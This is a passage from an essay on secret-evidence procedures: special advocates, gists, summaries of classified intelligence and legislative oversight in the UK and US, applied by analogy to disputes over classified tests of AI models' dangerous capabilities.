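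The advocates' most basic difficulty is the lack of instructions. If they find a damaging claim in the secret file, they cannot ask the excluded person whether there is an innocent explanation. Excluded people also have good reason not to testify, since they could face questions based on evidence they know nothing about. Ouseley found no claimant in the open judgments who gave oral evidence. This troubled him less than it did the advocates, because many closed issues concern matters on which the claimant could not have helped, and because documents and inconsistencies are often a better test of a witness than the witness's manner.

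The restrictions on contact also affect settlements. The government knows how strong its secret case is, but the claimant's own lawyers do not. Special advocates know too, but the government has routinely objected to their attending mediation. The advocates also said that the government often blocked their messages to the claimant's lawyers for revealing something about the merits, especially when the messages were encouraging. Ouseley saw a potential unfairness and recommended letting advocates attend mediation, where they could privately tell the government's team if it was misdescribing the closed evidence.

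Late disclosure makes the lack of instructions worse. Advocates said that government lawyers tended to withhold a whole document at first and leave the advocate to argue for releasing the harmless parts. By then the advocate had read the secret material and could no longer speak freely to the person about the parts that were released. The government complained that advocates were using requests to communicate to try to get secret material released. Ouseley could not say who was at fault, and recommended formal guidance stressing early disclosure.

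The advocates also had trouble finding out what earlier closed judgments said. Ministers had promised a searchable database of summaries while the 2013 Act was going through Parliament, but the advocates still had none when Ouseley reported. The Royal Courts of Justice in London kept paper copies of the judgments in a secure library, but when Ouseley visited, he learned that no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it. He did not think the lack of a database had given the government much of an advantage, since its lawyers had no database either and few of the judgments contained general principles. Government lawyers could, however, search their own files and ask colleagues what they remembered.

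There were also too few cleared people. Many potential recruits to the advocates' support office did not want to undergo the highest level of vetting. Training almost stopped during the review period, so new advocates learned on the job. In Northern Ireland, a shortage of vetted advocates delayed appointments, and appointed advocates sometimes had to travel to remote government sites to read the files.

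Ouseley concluded that the Act was doing broadly what Parliament intended, and that its most serious practical defect was the support for special advocates. Two limits on the review affect how much weight to give that conclusion. Its terms barred it from considering whether closed procedures were right in principle. The excluded people's own lawyers in England and Wales also sent no evidence, yet Ouseley repeatedly treated their silence as a sign that a problem was small.

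### The government's reply, and a search of a safe

The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) answered Ouseley's 20 recommendations on 29 May 2024, nearly six years after the review first fell due. The government agreed to propose rules to let advocates submit their own written case and to formally recognise the existing channels for vetted messages. It promised more training, an office in Belfast and two secure databases, one of summaries and one of full closed judgments. It refused to let advocates attend mediation, which it said dealt with open matters and usually took place outside secure premises. It also ruled out changing court rules in Northern Ireland to speed up older cases.

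Angus McCullough, a leading special advocate, called the reply a profound disappointment. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) objected that even the accepted recommendations came without dates or concrete steps, and refused to return to the role until the government had implemented Ouseley's report. The reply also promised to look for ways to publish the annual statistics sooner, but the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) appeared in June 2026, a year after the period it covers. Ouseley had thought the Act might allow six months at most.

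On 20 January 2026, security staff from the Government Legal Department, which represents ministers in court, entered the office of a special advocate, Rachel Toney, and took papers from her safe. Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office* reports that they also deleted files from her laptop. Toney was acting for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantánamo detainee who accuses the UK government of complicity in torture by the CIA. His solicitors, Bhatt Murphy, say in *High Court in Guantanamo detainee's torture claim* (2026) that the papers came from a related case about another detainee. Toney had successfully used them to argue for disclosure in al-Libi's case.

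The judge was Martin Chamberlain, the former barrister in the arms sales case. In *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, Chamberlain (2026) said the issues were of broad significance to the special advocate system. *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*, by Matrix Chambers, the chambers of one of al-Libi's barristers, summarises the main findings. The instruction came from lawyers at MI6. Chamberlain did not find that they had acted for an improper purpose, but he criticised the conduct of MI6, the Government Legal Department and the advocates' own support office. He found that there had never been any basis for suggesting that Toney had acted improperly. He put off deciding on further steps until the government had finished an internal review.

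Under the ruling, advocates may generally use closed documents only in the case for which they received them. But an advocate who knows from one case that the government is withholding something in another may ask the court for permission to use that knowledge. Evaluators who test several AI companies' models need a similar rule. It could stop them from passing one company's methods to another while still letting them report that a company's account conflicts with something they have seen elsewhere.

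### An expert to read the evidence

Special advocates are barristers, so they can notice without help that two witness statements conflict, but working out why a model scored low on a biological weapons test requires experience running such tests.

The British rules allow special advocates to call expert witnesses. The advocates told Ouseley that this power was largely illusory, and they had used it only once in five years, in a case about alleged informants in Afghanistan. Ouseley noted the point but made no recommendation, and the government's 2024 reply does not mention experts. The power may go unused partly because most closed cases depend on intelligence about people, but Britain still has almost no experience of testing technical evidence in this way. American defence teams can have experts cleared along with the lawyers, which seems the better starting point.

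An expert is useful only with access to the underlying records. Counsel's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* reports that, in a dispute over how much material the immigration commission's special advocates should receive, a court ordered the government to hand over the material on which an intelligence assessment had based its facts and conclusions. For an AI test, the equivalent would be the records of individual runs and the details of elicitation, rather than the testers' summary. Experts in dangerous-capability evaluations are scarce, and many of them work for AI companies. A government or court that wanted cleared experts would therefore have to vet them and check them for conflicts of interest before a dispute began.

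### A way to ask questions

Expertise alone would not replace the excluded person's knowledge. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told judges that its officers had followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying an agent's identity when they spoke to a BBC journalist. The journalist had been on the calls and knew this was false. No outside expert could have found the error from MI5's statement alone. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the High Court decided against contempt proceedings and MI5's chief apologised again.

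The same could happen with a secret AI test. Suppose a government agency concludes in a classified report that a company's model can plan a serious cyberattack. The company's engineers might know that the agency tested an early version, or one without the safeguards that users encounter. An advocate who cannot speak to them may never think to ask about this. If the company keeps the test secret instead, an outside scientist who tried the same task and got a different answer may have the missing fact.

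A strict ban on contact has a clear purpose in intelligence cases, where even a neutral question about a date or a place can tell the excluded person what the agency knows, and perhaps who told it. Questions about an AI test are usually safer, because asking which version the agency tested, or how many hours the testers spent on it, tells an attacker very little. It would therefore make sense to allow contact about method by default, as *Harkat* leans towards doing, and to vet only questions that touch on hazardous details. Britain already has a suitable channel for vetting, in which a government team separate from the one fighting the case checks an advocate's messages. Ouseley had seen no evidence that a special advocate had ever leaked secret material by accident. That is reassuring, although the advocates had been working under the strict ban.

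Courts can also avoid shutting out people who already know the secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal heard arguments in three stages in a dispute over whether the government had ordered Apple to maintain a capability to help the authorities (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The first stage was public, the second included Apple but excluded the campaign groups that had brought a related claim, and the third excluded both. The tribunal's own counsel argued for whoever was excluded. A similar hearing about a classified test could let the company's engineers discuss their own model and exclude them only when the agency described its attack methods.

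Such an advocate may be harder to arrange outside a court. In 2025, families of people killed in the 1998 Omagh bombing asked for special advocates at the public inquiry into whether the authorities could have prevented the attack. According to the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the applications for the appointment of special advocates*, the government argued that no law allowed special advocates in public inquiries. The chair said that an inquiry could not appoint them itself and could at most invite a government law officer to do so. A regulator that wanted a special advocate for AI test results would be wise to seek a law specifying who makes the appointment, preferably someone other than the government whose tests are in dispute.

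## How much must a summary say to be useful?

A special advocate can do little for someone who does not know the accusation. Courts therefore often require the government to give that person a gist, a summary of the secret evidence. The public also usually learns about secret evidence only from a summary. In criminal cases, American courts judge a summary by comparing it with the original, while the test in European human rights law is whether the person can answer the accusation.

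### The American test

The *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) sets the American test and allows summaries at two points in a criminal case. Section 4 covers documents that prosecutors have to hand over before trial. Prosecutors can ask to cut passages, substitute a summary, or substitute a statement admitting the facts that the classified material would tend to prove.

Section 6 covers classified information that the defence wants to use in court. The defence usually knows this material, either because its cleared lawyers have read it or because the defendant once worked with it. The judge holds a hearing and gives written reasons for each ruling. The hearing is private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one might expose secrets. When the judge allows the defence to use an item, prosecutors can offer a summary or an admission instead. The judge must accept the substitute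 if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* describes the Act as purely procedural, neither adding to nor reducing defendants' substantive rights. That fits a test that uses full disclosure as its baseline, so that the defendant is owed roughly the defence they could have made if nothing had been secret.

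Section 6 protects the defendant better than section 4. The text of section 4 does not include the "substantially the same ability" test, and if the judge reads the prosecutors' request in private, nobody argues against it. At a section 6 hearing, lawyers who have read the original can tell the judge what the summary leaves out.

An admission can be more useful than a summary. Suppose a defendant accused of smuggling weapons claims to have been working for the CIA. One sentence admitting that the agency was paying the defendant that year would help the defense more than a ten-page summary of the agency's file that left the point unclear. Similarly, an AI company could keep its logs private but admit that its testers spent only two days on elicitation.

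If the judge rejects every substitute, the Attorney General can file a sworn objection to disclosure. The judge must then bar the defendant from revealing the information, and normally must dismiss the charges. If dismissal would not serve the interests of justice, the judge can choose a lesser penalty, such as dropping some of the charges, striking out a witness's testimony, or finding against the government on the issue the secret concerns. The penalty does not take effect until the government has had a chance to appeal and then to withdraw its objection. If the appeal comes during a trial, the appeal court must hear the argument within four days and rule within another four.

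The Act also makes it harder to hide how often secrecy prevents a trial. If the Justice Department decides not to prosecute because classified information might be disclosed, an official must record what the information was and what damage its release might do. The Attorney General must report these cases to the intelligence committees of Congress twice a year.

### The European test

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals without charge if it suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. They could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which relied partly on secret evidence. In February 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on their complaints in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It accepted that the threat from al-Qaeda was an emergency and that the government had good reason to protect its sources. But it held that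 a special advocate could not do anything useful unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate "effective instructions".

A hearing could be fair even if the detainee did not see the evidence or learn its source. The court's example was an allegation that someone had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. A person who was elsewhere at the time could produce an alibi without knowing who had made the allegation. But if the open material contained only general assertions and the secret evidence was decisive, the hearing was unfair.

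The court applied this test to nine detainees. Five lost because the government had told them about particular purchases, documents, and meetings with named suspects. Two won because the government had told them little more than that it accused them of belonging to named extremist groups. The other two, accused of raising money for terrorism, also won. The government had shown one evidence of large sums passing through his bank account and the other evidence of raising money by fraud, but it had kept secret whatever linked the money to terrorism, which was the point they needed to dispute.

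In June 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the test to three men under control orders in *AF (No 3)*. The government had told one of them, known as AE, that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training before coming to Britain. This is close to the training camp example, but it gave no place or dates, so AE could do little except deny it.

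The Court of Appeal had held that there was no minimum a person must always be told, and that judges could consider the hearing as a whole, including whether disclosure would have made any difference. Stephen Sedley, the dissenting judge, objected that it was "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing only one side.

The Lords followed the European ruling, some of them with doubts. Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment, thought that experienced judges helped by special advocates could have identified the hopeless cases with little risk of injustice. But he saw good reasons for a firm rule. The government needed only reasonable grounds for suspicion, which can come from misreading facts that the suspect could explain. People also resent unexplained penalties, and the public needs to see that a hearing is fair. Lord Hoffmann agreed "with very considerable regret". He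 thought that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal is rarely refuted, and that the rule might destroy the system of control orders.

Hoffmann may be right about how often disclosure changes the result, but nobody can measure this from cases in which the suspect never had a chance to reply. The judge who decides that disclosure would make no difference has also heard only the government's evidence. The firm rule requiring disclosure is safer for AI tests too. A company told only that its model "gives meaningful help with biological weapons" can only deny it. To take an invented example, the company could investigate a claim that a particular version, with its safeguards off, solved 14 of 20 troubleshooting tasks after 40 hours of elicitation, and those details would not help an attacker much.

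The European test also requires the government to stop relying on evidence if it cannot give a sufficient gist of it without exposing a source. If too little evidence remains, the judge must quash the order. Lord Hope accepted that this could happen often. He thought that where detail mattered, "detail must be met with detail", and that the system was unsustainable if the government could not provide that detail in many cases.

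### Where the right to a gist stops

Two years later the UK Supreme Court limited the rule in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011). Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin over a plot to attack transatlantic flights. The police released his brother without charge, but a court convicted his cousin. Nothing suggested that Tariq was involved. He claimed that the Home Office had discriminated against him as a Muslim of Pakistani origin, and the employment tribunal decided to hear some of the evidence without him.

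By eight to one, the Supreme Court held that Tariq had no absolute right to a gist, because his liberty was not at stake. The majority asked whether secrecy would damage "the very essence" of a fair trial, and thought that an independent tribunal and a special advocate were protection enough. If a gist were always required, it feared, the government would have to pay bad claims or courts would have to refuse to hear them. Lord Kerr dissented, saying that defeating a claim with evidence hidden from the claimant breached a basic right that only unambiguous legislation could remove. Graham (2018) reports that the European Court of Human Rights approved the majority's approach in 2018.

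Tariq knew roughly why he had lost his clearance, which makes his case less stark than AE's, but the majority's reasoning does not depend on that. When an AI company challenges an official decision about its model, nobody's liberty is usually at stake, so the company could not count on receiving a gist. A government that wants companies to be able to contest secret test results would be wise to put the right to a gist into law.

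### The mosaic argument

Governments have a general reason to resist requests for more detail, called the mosaic argument. Each detail may be harmless, but an adversary who collects enough of them can work out the secret.

In principle, facts that reveal little separately can identify someone when combined. Suppose an informant is one of 64 people, and a summary mentions the city, the month and other facts about what the informant saw. If each fact rules out half of the people still under suspicion, any one fact leaves 32 candidates, but six together leave only the informant. The same might happen with test tasks. Publishing one task with the pathogen's name removed is probably safe, but publishing two hundred would show which steps the testers consider difficult, and a specialist might guess some of the names.

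The argument that details may become dangerous in combination can justify withholding anything. Any detail, even the date of a test or the number of people who ran it, could be the last piece of information an adversary needs. Someone who has not seen the other pieces cannot prove otherwise, and an official who says a combination would be dangerous may refuse to describe it on the grounds that the description would be dangerous too.

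A judge or cleared reviewer can test the argument in private. The official should have to say which secret is at risk, which other pieces an adversary probably has, and how much this piece would add. In the informant example, the government could probably release the first fact, which narrows the field from 64 to 32, but the sixth identifies the informant. What is already public also matters, since repeating a published fact adds nothing.

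Officials do withhold more than they need to. In Tariq's case, the tribunal had to show a minister its reasons for holding closed hearings before releasing them. The minister had one paragraph shortened and another removed. The restriction ended within two months, and Tariq received the full text. Lord Mance, who wrote the lead judgment in the UK Supreme Court, thought nothing in the two paragraphs looked likely to affect national security. He suspected the special advocate had persuaded the government to release them. The government evidently decided it could do without the cuts, even if, as a defender of the mosaic argument might say, a judge cannot tell by looking at a detail whether it is dangerous.

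Under the American and European tests, no one has to decide whether the mosaic argument is right in a particular case. A government can withhold a necessary detail, but it must then give up the charge, order or evidence that depends on it. Officials therefore have to weigh how much they need to keep the detail secret. When the government is only informing the public, it has nothing comparable to lose by withholding a detail.

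### Two versions of the same estimate

The best-documented failure of a public summary concerns Iraq. In September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, of Iraq's weapons programmes. One member, Richard Durbin, also asked for an unclassified summary so that the public could understand the issue. The agencies completed the classified estimate on 1 October and released a public paper three days later. The committee published its comparison of the two in July 2004.

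| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that" all its key parts are active | All its key parts are active |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes that could help enrich uranium | Most agencies see them as evidence of a nuclear programme, but the Energy Department thinks they are probably not part of it | "Most intelligence specialists" think they are for enrichment, but "some" think they are for conventional weapons |
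| Drones | Probably for biological weapons, though a footnote records that Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably for biological weapons |
| Biological attack on the United States | Iraq would attempt one if the regime feared imminent destruction, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could use biological agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public. It also found that the dissenting agencies were widely regarded as the main experts on the points in dispute. The Energy Department employed the government's nuclear specialists, and Air Force intelligence had the main responsibility for analysing drones. A reader who learned that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes could not know that the dissenters were regarded as the main experts.

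The word "most" was misleading even in the classified estimate. Four agencies thought the tubes were for nuclear weapons and two did not, but two of the four were intelligence collectors that did not assess all the evidence. The agencies that did assess it were split two to two.

This could happen without anyone lying. The public paper had begun in May 2002 as a separate project, requested by senior White House and departmental officials. The intelligence officer in charge told the analyst drafting it to avoid "we" because it was not clear which body would publish it. The officer described this as a matter of style and assumed that readers would understand from the heading "key judgments" that everything under it was an assessment. When the agencies later put the estimate's main findings into the public paper, they left out "we judge" and "we assess". The committee pointed out that a 1998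 public paper on the same subject had expressed doubt almost without using "we", with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

The officials said they did not name the dissenting agencies because, if Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it might use this as a cover story. That was a reasonable worry, but the public paper had already revealed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. So leaving out the Energy Department's name mainly hid how much weight the objection deserved.

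Style does not explain the added phrase about the US homeland either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that neither the CIA's director nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had inserted it. Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, stressed that the changes "broke all in one direction". Removing hedges always makes claims stronger, so the pattern does not prove that anyone intended to exaggerate. The historian John Prados is more suspicious. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, he points to a July 2002 draft of the public paper, written before Congress had asked for the estimate. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons, but that finding does not explain why the White House wanted the paper.

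The CIA's work on Iraq and al-Qaeda lost its caveats in a similar way. In classified testimony in September 2002, the CIA's director said reports of Iraqi training for al-Qaeda came from "sources of varying reliability". In February 2003, he publicly attributed the information on poison and gas training to "credible and reliable sources".

Paul Kerr (2004) reports in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* the committee's finding that the classified estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. An accurate summary of the estimate would therefore still have been wrong about Iraq, but keeping the doubts in the public paper would have told readers how uncertain the agencies were.

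### Who read the original

Every member of Congress could read the full 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, as could aides with clearances. Most senators seem not to have done so before the Senate voted to authorise war on 11 October. In 2007 The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* reported a survey of those who had voted. Twenty-two said they had read all 92 pages, 38 had not or could not remember, and the rest declined to comment or did not reply.

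The true number may be lower, since admitting to not having read it was embarrassing by then. One former senator, John Edwards, had recently claimed to have read it and then withdrawn the claim. The Washington Post, citing sign-in logs, had reported in 2004 that only six senators read it, but a spokeswoman for the committee's chairman told The Hill that no record existed. A former intelligence aide was certain the number was below ten.

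Many senators relied on briefings and shorter summaries instead of reading the whole intelligence estimate. Those who read it did not all reach the same conclusion. Patrick Leahy said it was enough to make him vote against the war, while Pat Roberts said it had convinced him that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If busy people are likely to read only the summary, access to the original is a weak safeguard, so the summary has to be good enough to rely on.

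### What makes a summary fail

Summaries are most likely to mislead when the people writing them have a stake in the conclusion. Officials preparing the case for war asked for the public paper on Iraq, and the agencies that wrote it were summarising their own work. An AI company that summarises a test of a model it wants to sell is in a similar position. Even honest staff may think a cut that helps the company is harmless. Under section 6 of the American Act, prosecutors can draft a summary, but a judge hears from the other side and decides whether it is adequate.

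Removing hedges from a summary does particular damage because readers cannot see that anything is missing. Unlike a blacked-out paragraph, a sentence that begins "Iraq has" gives no sign that a hedge was cut. Hedges sometimes need to stay secret. For example, admitting that the agencies had little information on Iraq's chemical stockpile might have told Saddam Hussein that his concealment was working. In most AI tests, though, a summary could safely include how confident the testers were, and which experts disagreed and why.

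A biased summary can do less harm if someone who has read the original is allowed to correct it in public. The senators who read the Iraq estimate could not quote its classified doubts to voters. The government released the estimate's key judgements in July 2003, four months after the invasion. UPI (2004) reported that the White House and the CIA refused to give the committee the one-page summary of the estimate that the agencies had prepared for President Bush, so the committee could not check whether he had seen the dissents.

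Outside evaluators who can compare a company's public and private accounts of risk, as some have done for Anthropic, need permission to say where the two differ. A correction does not have to reveal the secret information. In 2002, the US government could have corrected its public account of Iraq's aluminum tubes with one sentence saying that its own nuclear experts disagreed about them.

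## What can legislators do with what they hear in closed session?

Legislators often leave closed sessions with information they must keep secret, as did the senators who read the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq. Their options depend largely on whether they may consult anyone who understands the information and on who decides what they can publish.

### How secrets reach Congress

In the mid-1970s, congressional investigators exposed illegal spying on Americans and plots to kill foreign leaders. The Senate and the House then each set up a permanent intelligence committee. The law requires the president to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They meet mostly in closed session, and their cleared staff can read files and question officials between hearings.

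Legislators can act on what they hear mainly through their control of spending. The annual intelligence authorisation bill comes with a classified annex, in which the committees set out spending by programme and often tell agencies to start or stop an activity. This lets them act on a secret without revealing it. Other members of Congress can read the annex in a secure room, but they can vote without reading it, as they could with the Iraq estimate.

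Publishing a secret is much harder. Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate committee can vote to disclose classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide. The Senate appears never to have overridden a president this way. In 2018, with President Trump's approval, the House committee's Republican majority used the House version of the rule to release a memo criticising the Carter Page wiretap applications. Trump at first blocked the Democrats' reply, and the public saw a redacted version three weeks after the Republican memo.

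A member can also reveal the information in Congress. The Constitution protects what legislators say there, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record without facing prosecution. But a chamber can expel a member or take away a committee seat, so members who object usually hint instead. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law. In 2013 he publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so, and the public found out three months later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

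### Notice to eight people

For the most sensitive covert actions (secret operations to influence events abroad), the president can choose to tell only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this arrangement to 1980, when President Jimmy Carter sent a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees first. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

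The president may limit notice of a covert operation to eight senior members of Congress only after finding that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests require it. The eight are entitled to notice before the operation begins, the reasons for the limit, and updates on any significant change. Since 2010 the president has had to put the reasons in writing and, within 180 days, either give the full intelligence committees access or tell all their members why not.

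The eight can object to the president but cannot veto an operation. They can also try to persuade Congress not to refill the fund that pays for covert action, though they would probably have to tell colleagues something to do so. The senators who sponsored the 1980 law expected the eight to decide when to inform the full committees, but the committees never wrote rules for this. According to members of Congress, the executive branch set the terms. In 2009 the House committee tried to take control of limited briefings, but the White House threatened a veto and the proposal failed.

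### What a briefing was worth to Senator Rockefeller

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush began a programme under which the National Security Agency eavesdropped without warrants on international calls and emails of people in the United States with suspected links to al-Qaeda. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, was one of the few members briefed on it. In July 2003, after one of these briefings, he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney, "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities", according to CBS News.

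Rockefeller explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that the security restrictions prevented him from consulting staff or lawyers. *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010), a post on the blog emptywheel, points out that he did recognise that the programme resembled a data-mining project the Senate was about to stop funding. He could see roughly what kind of programme it was, but he had no way to find out whether it was legal or how it worked. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. The journalist James Risen, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

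In March 2004, eight months after Rockefeller's letter, senior Justice Department lawyers who had studied the programme refused to certify part of it as lawful. Several prepared to resign, and Bush changed the programme. These lawyers had the legal training and access that Rockefeller lacked, though another lawyer in the same department had earlier approved the programme.

The briefings also helped the administration after newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005, because it could say that congressional leaders had known. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* reports that Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. Rockefeller replied that he had made his concerns known from the first day. His letter proved that he had objected at least once, but the public could not have seen it until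 the programme was revealed.

Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained to Bush in January 2006 that members at these briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. She also argued that the law allowed limited notice only for covert action, and that a surveillance programme did not qualify.

A legislator who heard in a similar briefing about a test of an AI model's biological weapons capabilities, and had no cleared biologist to consult, would face much the same difficulty.

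### Why governments keep briefings small

Governments mainly argue that every extra listener could leak, and some legislators have leaked. In 1976 the House refused to publish its own inquiry's report on the intelligence agencies, and someone leaked it to the press within weeks. In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a member of the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan officer linked to two killings had been on the CIA's payroll. Torricelli thought he was exposing a crime, but an agency that recruits informants would mainly notice that it could no longer promise them secrecy. Foreign governments may also share less if they expect a committee to see their material.

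Supporters of limited notice add that eight senior politicians have more influence than their lack of staff suggests, because they can complain directly to the president. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House committee, called the claim that briefed members were powerless "nuts". He said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed.

These are good reasons to limit the number of listeners, particularly during an operation that a leak could wreck, but weaker reasons to forbid a listener to consult a cleared lawyer or engineer, since that would add only one or two people. Leaks also do not come mainly from legislatures. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had been a source for the newspaper story about the warrantless eavesdropping, and Snowden was a contractor for the agency whose files he took. Negotiators in Congress wrote in 1991 that they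 expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge of these operations among its own staff as strictly as it did in Congress.

### Six million pages on the CIA's network

Similarly, the leaders of the intelligence committees were at first the only legislators who knew about the harsh interrogation methods in the CIA's post-2001 detention programme. The rest of the Senate committee heard about them in September 2006, on the day Bush acknowledged the programme publicly. In March 2009, after news that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate.

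This time the legislators had expert staff and the original documents. The CIA would not send the files to the Senate, so the staff worked in a CIA building in Virginia, on a computer network that the agency built and ran, with one part reserved for the committee. CIA contractors read every document before releasing it to the staff, who eventually received more than six million pages. In 2010 the staff noticed that about 920 documents or pages they had already received were missing. The CIA had removed them and later apologised.

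The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review of the same files. These became important in 2013, when the CIA disputed findings that the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said the review had supported. The staff had taken a printed copy to the Senate. When CIA officials realised this, they searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the review, and a CIA lawyer reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

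Feinstein accused the CIA of spying on the committee in a Senate speech in March 2014, and its director, John Brennan, denied it. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files and that they had reviewed some staff emails. The inspector general also found that the report to the Justice Department rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network.

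An outside evaluator who works on an AI company's computers is exposed in the same way, since the company may be able to see the evaluator's searches and which files the evaluator finds suspicious. A written agreement on access to the evaluator's notes, with logs held outside the company, would at least rule out misunderstanding as an excuse for improper access.

### The fight over redactions

The committee approved its full study of about 6,700 pages in December 2012. In April 2014 it voted to seek the release of a 500-page summary, approximately, with its findings. The White House let the CIA lead the declassification review, although the study was about the CIA's own conduct.

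The version that came back in August had about 15% of the text blacked out. The committee had already given CIA officers false names, but the agency wanted to remove those too, which would have kept readers from seeing that the same officer appeared in several episodes. Feinstein refused to publish until the two sides negotiated, and when the summary appeared on 9 December 2014, about 7% was still blacked out. The committee had concluded that harsh interrogation was not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about it. It counted at least 119 detainees, of whom at least 26 had not met the CIA's own standard for detention.

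The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed the report's conclusion about whether the interrogations had worked, and published their replies on the same day. They fairly criticized its method, because the staff had interviewed none of the officers involved. The staff had relied on documents and earlier interview records because a criminal investigation was under way.

The public summary led Congress to pass a law in 2015 limiting all US agencies to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. The full study is still secret. Richard Burr, who took over as chair in 2015, asked the executive branch to return its copies. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the study belonged to Congress, so the freedom of information law does not cover it. President Barack Obama kept a copy among his presidential papers, so at least one should survive.

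### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The UK's equivalent, the Intelligence and Security Committee, has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. Parliament appoints them from the prime minister's nominees, and they elect their own chair. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee can require information from the agencies it oversees, including MI5, MI6 and the electronic spying agency GCHQ. The main exception is current operations, on which the agencies provide information voluntarily. A minister can also refuse a request on limited grounds.

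The committee sends each report to the prime minister before Parliament sees it. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. In practice the committee and the agencies negotiate the cuts first, and asterisks mark each one in the published text. The prime minister also controls the timing. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in British politics on 17 October 2019, and he had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for the December election. He approved it soon afterwards, but the committee had lapsed with the old Parliament, and a new one did not meet until July 2020, when it published the report. Voters in December therefore could not consider the report's finding that the government had not looked for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

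When the committee investigated whether British officers had been involved in the mistreatment of detainees after 2001, the prime minister, Theresa May, would not let it question officers who had been in junior posts at the time. Its staff went through about 40,000 documents, but the committee decided that it could not produce an authoritative account without those officers, so it stopped work and published what it had in June 2018. It had found 232 cases in which British personnel went on supplying questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected mistreatment, but it did not have the evidence to settle why, or who was responsible. In 2019 the government refused to set up a judge-led inquiry.

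The committee's staff worked within the Cabinet Office, a central government department that the committee partly oversees. The government had agreed in 2013 that they should move out and that safeguards would protect them in the meantime. In its May *Press Notice* (2025), the committee said the safeguards had been "comprehensively dismantled". The Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) gives its resources since the 2013 Act as the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff and £1.84 million, while the agencies had grown enormously. By April 2026, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026), the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in resources the committee wanted. A press notice from that February still listed a Cabinet Office email address for the committee's press officer.

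Parliament gave the committee more power in the same month. On 4 February the House of Commons demanded the government's papers on the vetting and appointment of Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, and directed that any that might harm national security or international relations go to the committee. Officials and the committee disagreed over who would have the final say on publication. According to the committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of 26 February, officials then confirmed in writing that nobody in government, including the prime minister, could overrule it. In March the committee considered its first proposed redaction and ordered the cut, according to a further *Press Notice* (2026). One case is not much evidence, but the committee did not use its new authority to publish everything.

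### A secret that Parliament did not know about

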